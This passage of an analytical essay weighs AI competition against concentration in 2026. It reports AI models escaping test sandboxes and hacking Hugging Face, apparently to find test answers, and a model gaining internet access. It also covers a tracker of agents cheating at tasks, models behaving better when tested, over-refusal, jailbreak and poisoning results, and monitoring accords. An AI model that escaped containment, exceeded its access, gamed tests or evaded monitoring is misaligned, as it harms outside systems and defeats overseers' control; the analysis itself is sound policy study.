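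Somebody would also have to decide which ideas to test, because a million automated researchers would share the same chips and could not each have a full-scale training run. At Anthropic people still set the general direction, so the same managers' judgement would shape much more work. Automation therefore weakens the argument that having many laboratories lets more people work on a problem, but it may strengthen the argument that having many lets different people choose what to test.

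Automated research could also make a short lag matter much more. A follower four months behind Anthropic in August 2026 would have had roughly the systems Anthropic had in April. If the automated share grew steadily from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August, it was between 2 and 6 per cent in April, depending on whether it grew by a constant factor or a constant amount each month. The follower would be automating a small fraction of its research while the leader automated a quarter. Hinton and colleagues warn that in this way a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or country. Followers have so far stayed close by learning from what leaders release, which would become much harder if a leader used its best systems mainly to build the next ones.

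## What safety gains from having fewer developers, and what progress loses

If a lead of a few months can become decisive, every laboratory has more reason to hurry and less reason to stop for safety checks. Models of AI races predicted this, and people who want fewer developers rely on that prediction. It could first be tested against real events in 2026, when several companies' AI systems broke out of their test environments and the companies then publicly tried to slow down.

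### Rivals and precautions

The clearest sign that rivalry can weaken precautions is a clause OpenAI added to its safety rules in April 2025, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since 2024. Neither clause shows that a company lowered its standards, but both let the least careful developer influence other developers' standards, and a sole developer would not need such a clause.

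Rivalry has also produced checks that a sole developer could not have. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. A company designs its tests around the problems it has thought of, so a rival's tests can catch problems it missed.

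Competition for staff may also help safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterwards. He has an obvious interest in believing this. He also admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

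Rivalry can have both effects because some precautions slow a company down much more than others. A company can hire an auditor or publish a test without falling behind, and its reputation may improve, but it could lose its lead by holding back a model for six months. So competition probably encourages visible precautions that cause little delay and discourages long delays.

### Trying to slow down together

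In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. They had apparently concluded that the site might hold the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

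In late July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers included Anthropic's Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose companies face this pressure themselves. Some signers had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a plan would be better than panic. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

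On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

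The pause itself was cheap. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, two weeks of progress is worth about half a point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that new monitoring increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. Suppose the same surcharge applied to all of a laboratory's compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, the laboratory would fall behind by

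ln 1.2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.11 years

or about six weeks. OpenAI also reported significant costs and delays from rebuilding its research environments, without giving a figure, and these may have mattered more.

Outsiders could not check why OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Yicai, describes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 per cent in a quarter, which disappointed some investors because Anthropic's was growing much faster. That gave OpenAI a motive both to hurry and to explain away any delay.

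On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on all the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
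2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

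Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman thought the work could begin without one (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate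 itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

The plaintiffs' worry has some basis in economics. As in the earlier patent example, companies pay for invention partly because rivals threaten them. An agreement to slow down reduces that threat, so the companies that join it may profit whether or not it makes anyone safer.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and afterwards ran frontier training without a live internet connection. On 28 September it also held back the model Astra 6.1, which had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests.

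The next day President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

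The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump had said that morning he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). In December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

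Rivals agreed on checks but not on pace. OpenAI promised almost at once to copy Anthropic's evaluators, but there is no public sign that any other company paused training because OpenAI had. PYMNTS titled its report on the August pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In November, less than two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic retook the technical lead with Claude Fable 5.2. This fits the expectation that competing companies will take easy precautions but rarely accept long delays. It does not make the essay insincere, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and the model was probably well advanced by September.

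Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. No company could wait that long alone, because rivals only a few months behind would overtake it. A merged American project could wait longer than a single company, but only until Chinese developers caught up.

A merger would not have prevented the accidents, which happened while individual laboratories were testing their own models. A single project would need to run the same kinds of tests. It might stop for longer after an accident, but it might also hide it more easily.

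### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would keep them in front. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their fear that a slowdown could consolidate the frontier laboratories' power just as many others are trying to catch up. The newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same argument about the White House accord, whose measures could become law. If they did, the signatories would have written rules they already meet, because they have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, while smaller developers would have to build all of this from nothing. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*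 reports that the state-run *China Daily* made a similar complaint on China's behalf, comparing Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The companies reply that the rules should apply only at the frontier. Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working there, according to an analysis in Lawfare. This answers much of the worry about cost, provided that the law defines the frontier by capability or compute and keeps the definition up to date. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a frontier laboratory could easily pay it, but most start-ups would be ruined. An exemption would protect a start-up building on somebody else's model, but one trying to become the next SpaceXAI would have to start paying just as it became a serious rival.

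Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, followers catch up, and a four-month standstill would wipe out the present lead over open-weight models. If everyone slows down equally, the ranking stays roughly the same. The leaders would benefit most from the version Musk described, in which research continues but companies release less of it. Followers would then have less to learn from, while the leaders' internal models kept improving. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Whatever their merits for security, those measures would slow the followers more than the leaders.

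### Comparing agents that cheat

With several developers, people can compare how safe their products are. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a tracker showing how often AI agents cheated at tasks in 25 test scenarios. These are some of its results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
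| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If Google were the only developer, a cheating rate of 8 per cent might look like the best anyone could do. OpenAI's result shows that a much lower rate is possible, and gives customers and regulators a reason to ask other companies why they have not achieved it. The model that cheated least came from the company that had paused twice, which suggests that the pauses may have helped, though one case cannot show that they did. A low score is also not conclusive, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

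The comparison does not help people harmed by the worst agents. If the best agent in the table did 90 per cent of all tasks and the worst did 10 per cent, the total rate of cheating would be about 7 per cent, and the worst agent would account for nine-tenths of it. This is the strongest safety argument for having fewer developers, because raising the average does little good while the weakest systems remain in use.

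But having fewer developers would not necessarily remove the weakest systems. Google made both Gemini models, whose rates differ almost as much as any two in the table. A government choosing one company to run a single project might also choose badly. If it picked at random among these four, and each used its better model from the table, the expected rate would be about 16 per cent. A legal maximum on cheating would target the worst agents directly and leave every developer that could meet it in business. But regulators would need tests that companies could not simply train their models to pass, and they could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

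### The dispute over open weights

The main security objection to open release is that it can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a closed model, repair it or block a customer who misuses it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough compute can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. If Amodei is right about the danger from agent swarms, a comparable open model could follow within months, and nobody could switch it off.

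Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects evidence against Chinese open models. In a 2025 US government evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as those built on American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. Somebody could also plant a hidden weakness during training, and researchers have shown that 250 doctored documents can be enough. No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has done this, but a user would find it very hard to rule out.

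Most of these results are more about particular developers than about openness. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same evaluation. This is reassuring for a hospital that wants to run an open model safely. It is much less reassuring for anyone worried about criminals removing the safeguards, because those of gpt-oss can be removed too.

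An open model also helped Hugging Face respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. During the attack, its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. If every capable model had belonged to one cautious project, they might have had nothing to use. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* describes Silicon Valley as divided after the incident, with prominent figures both defending and opposing open-weight models.

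The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do and how long defenders have had to prepare. Releasing a year-old model adds little risk if people have already learned to guard against its dangerous abilities. Releasing the most capable hacking model in existence could do great harm.

### Ways to keep several developers

A law could slow every laboratory without merging them, as Gan's race model suggests. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Several teams could still try different ideas. But a regulator would need to know a lot about unpublished research to enforce a speed limit, and might forbid a promising method because it looked too fast. Foreign laboratories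 would also have to accept similar limits, or the rule would eventually give them the lead.

The big laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now release such models irregularly, so start-ups cannot plan around them. The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the companies' valuable secrets. The institute accepts that the range of suitable models is narrow. If the evaluators rejected one model after another, the laboratories would keep their legal protection while the public got little in return. Although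 regular releases would spread AI more widely, most outsiders would still be adapting designs that a few companies had chosen.

Another proposal would centralise only pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. One closely monitored project would do this for the whole Western world and assess the results for catastrophic risks. More than five competing companies would then adapt the model, build products and sell access. The project would not be allowed to sell anything, so it could not overcharge customers or favour its own products.

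This might preserve more variety than it seems to, because post-training appears to be the main reason that models give such similar answers, and the companies would still do most of that separately. A company could also still make a discovery like OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came largely from reinforcement learning on top of pre-training. But nobody outside the project could try a replacement for the Transformer at full scale. The companies would also still be racing on reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI paused in August. Having the project take over that stage as well would be safer, but it would leave the companies much less to invent. The project would also need its own AI research agents, so a lot would depend on whether anyone could stop it from using them for other purposes.

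For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center looked for variety away from the frontier, interviewing 36 people and mapping nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that everywhere else there are working alternatives that do not depend on matching the frontier. Most of these projects are outside the safety debate about the most powerful systems, so a government could encourage them without adding another competitor to the race to build such systems. However, the systems' builders wrote the paper's three case studies, so these are not independent evidence of how well the systems work. Researchers who want to test a new frontier model design would still need to persuade one of the few organisations that can afford to train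 it.
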